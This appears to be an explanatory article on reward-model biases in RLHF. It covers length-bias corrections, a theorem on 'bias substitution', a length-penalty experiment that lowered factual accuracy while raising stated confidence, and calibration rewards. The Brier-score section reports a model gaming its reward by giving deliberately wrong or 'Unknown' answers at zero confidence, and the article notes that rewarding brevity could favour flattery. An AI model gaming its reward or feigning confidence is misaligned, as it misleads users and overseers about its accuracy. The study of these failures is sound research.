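Rewarding facts leaves the rewards for style in place. Removing the style rewards should restore accuracy if they favoured false answers. In one published method, post-hoc reward calibration, developers plot a reward model's scores against answer length, fit a smooth curve, and subtract the curve's value from each answer's score. Suppose 400-word answers average 3 points and 100-word answers average 1. A 400-word answer that scored 3.5 then keeps 0.5 and a 100-word answer that scored 1.2 keeps 0.2, so the long answer's lead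 shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.3.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this method on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Training, however, compares only answers to the same prompt. Among those, the four most recent reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. According to AlpacaEval's AI judge, best-of-N selection with the corrected scores lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two.

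A method by Fein and colleagues did better. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates them, and removes that direction. This brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them.

### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

Even a correction that works perfectly on a benchmark can lower accuracy in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let a reward model's score be the sum of three features, length, confident tone and accuracy, of which only accuracy matters. If the features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, the ideal RLHF solution shifts their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ holds their variances and covariances and $c$ lists the weights in the reward. Changing the weight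 on length from 1 to 0 therefore has these effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{tone}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{tone})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{accuracy})}{\beta}$$

Four starting models, with $\beta = 1$, give four different outcomes.

| Covariance of length with tone | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in tone | Change in accuracy | Name |
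|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark's answers are the same in every row, so every benchmark score is too. The theorem holds even for a benchmark that includes the true quality of each answer. It assumes that the benchmark's answers don't come from the starting model, which is usually true.

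A second theorem states that measuring accuracy and the other features in the trained model's own answers is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly, since those measurements define the outcomes. The advice to take these measurements is still sound, because none of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of them.

The term "bias substitution" covers any change in an unwanted feature, so the third row qualifies even though the tone becomes less assertive there. The tone can become more assertive only if the starting model's longer answers are less assertive than its shorter ones, which is plausible because hedges add words.

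### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each setting.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
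| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Training against the reward model without a penalty didn't change accuracy or calibration, so optimizing for preferences doesn't always harm them. The largest penalty cut TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points, while multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall. With only four runs, the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%.

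Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted optimization from length to confidence. There is good evidence of a harmful side effect, but this explanation for it is less certain. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the change occurred because the reward model scores confident answers higher. There was also little length bias to remove, since answers grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty. The penalty may have been too strong for a model that wasn't verbose.

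The run has no win rate, so we don't know whether judges would have preferred its shorter answers. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. However, in a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people asking whether they had behaved badly, replies endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so rewarding brevity on similar data could also favour flattery.

### Rewarding honest confidence

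A model that can't avoid an error can at least attach a low confidence to it. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about the goalkeeper's birth year. If it states 70%, its expected penalty is

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

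Stating 100% raises the penalty to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. Stating its true confidence minimizes the model's penalty for a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. It can avoid the penalty entirely by giving a deliberately wrong birth year with a stated confidence of 0%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several texts. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model learned to exploit it, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

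The remedy is to pay for correctness as well. A correct answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $1 - k(1-c)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-kc^2$. A model that is right with probability $p$ and says so expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$ this equals $p^2$, so trying always helps. With $k = 2$ it is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a certain error, so it does better by giving up.

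The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which the researchers removed two random source texts from each question, and on the easiest third of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 3B | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
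| Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k = 2$, the model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a reader might prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 20% chance of being right. The losses on easier questions are harder to defend. On DeepMath, the model stopped answering questions that it got right more than half the time when trained for correctness. It may have stopped answering them early in training, while it was still unlikely to be right, and so never improved.

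The version with $k = 1$ kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training on these sets, and gave well-calibrated confidence on another mathematics set where correctness-only training left the model overconfident. It is also closely related to the abstention thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine an examiner who deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, draws $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is above $t$. The average scores are then

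$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

which are exactly the rewards for $k = 1$. The model is rewarded as if it had faced every threshold at once.

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on short answers, but did not report win rates or how detailed the answers were. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores even when the answers are wrong, so a chatbot that expresses its uncertainty honestly might well lose comparisons that it would win by feigning confidence.

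### Whether the trade-off disappears

The trade-off can disappear when the trained model is compared with the model before training. Chen and colleagues' model with the preference term made more true claims and fewer false ones than the original, and GPT-4o preferred it.

A harder test would compare it with a model trained only to win, but Chen and colleagues didn't train one on the preference term alone. In *FLAME*, training on both kinds of pairs matched the win rate of standard DPO, though the model still made more false claims in biographies than before DPO. Wang and colleagues' results varied by model. Compared with rewarding key points alone, the balanced reward lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 37.6% to 29.2% but left the DeepSeek model's at about 6%.

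The trade-off therefore shrinks in each of these cases and disappears in some. Language models judged all of these comparisons, usually without access to sources. Giving the judge sources would probably shrink the remaining trade-off on factual questions, because answers would then win votes for being accurate.
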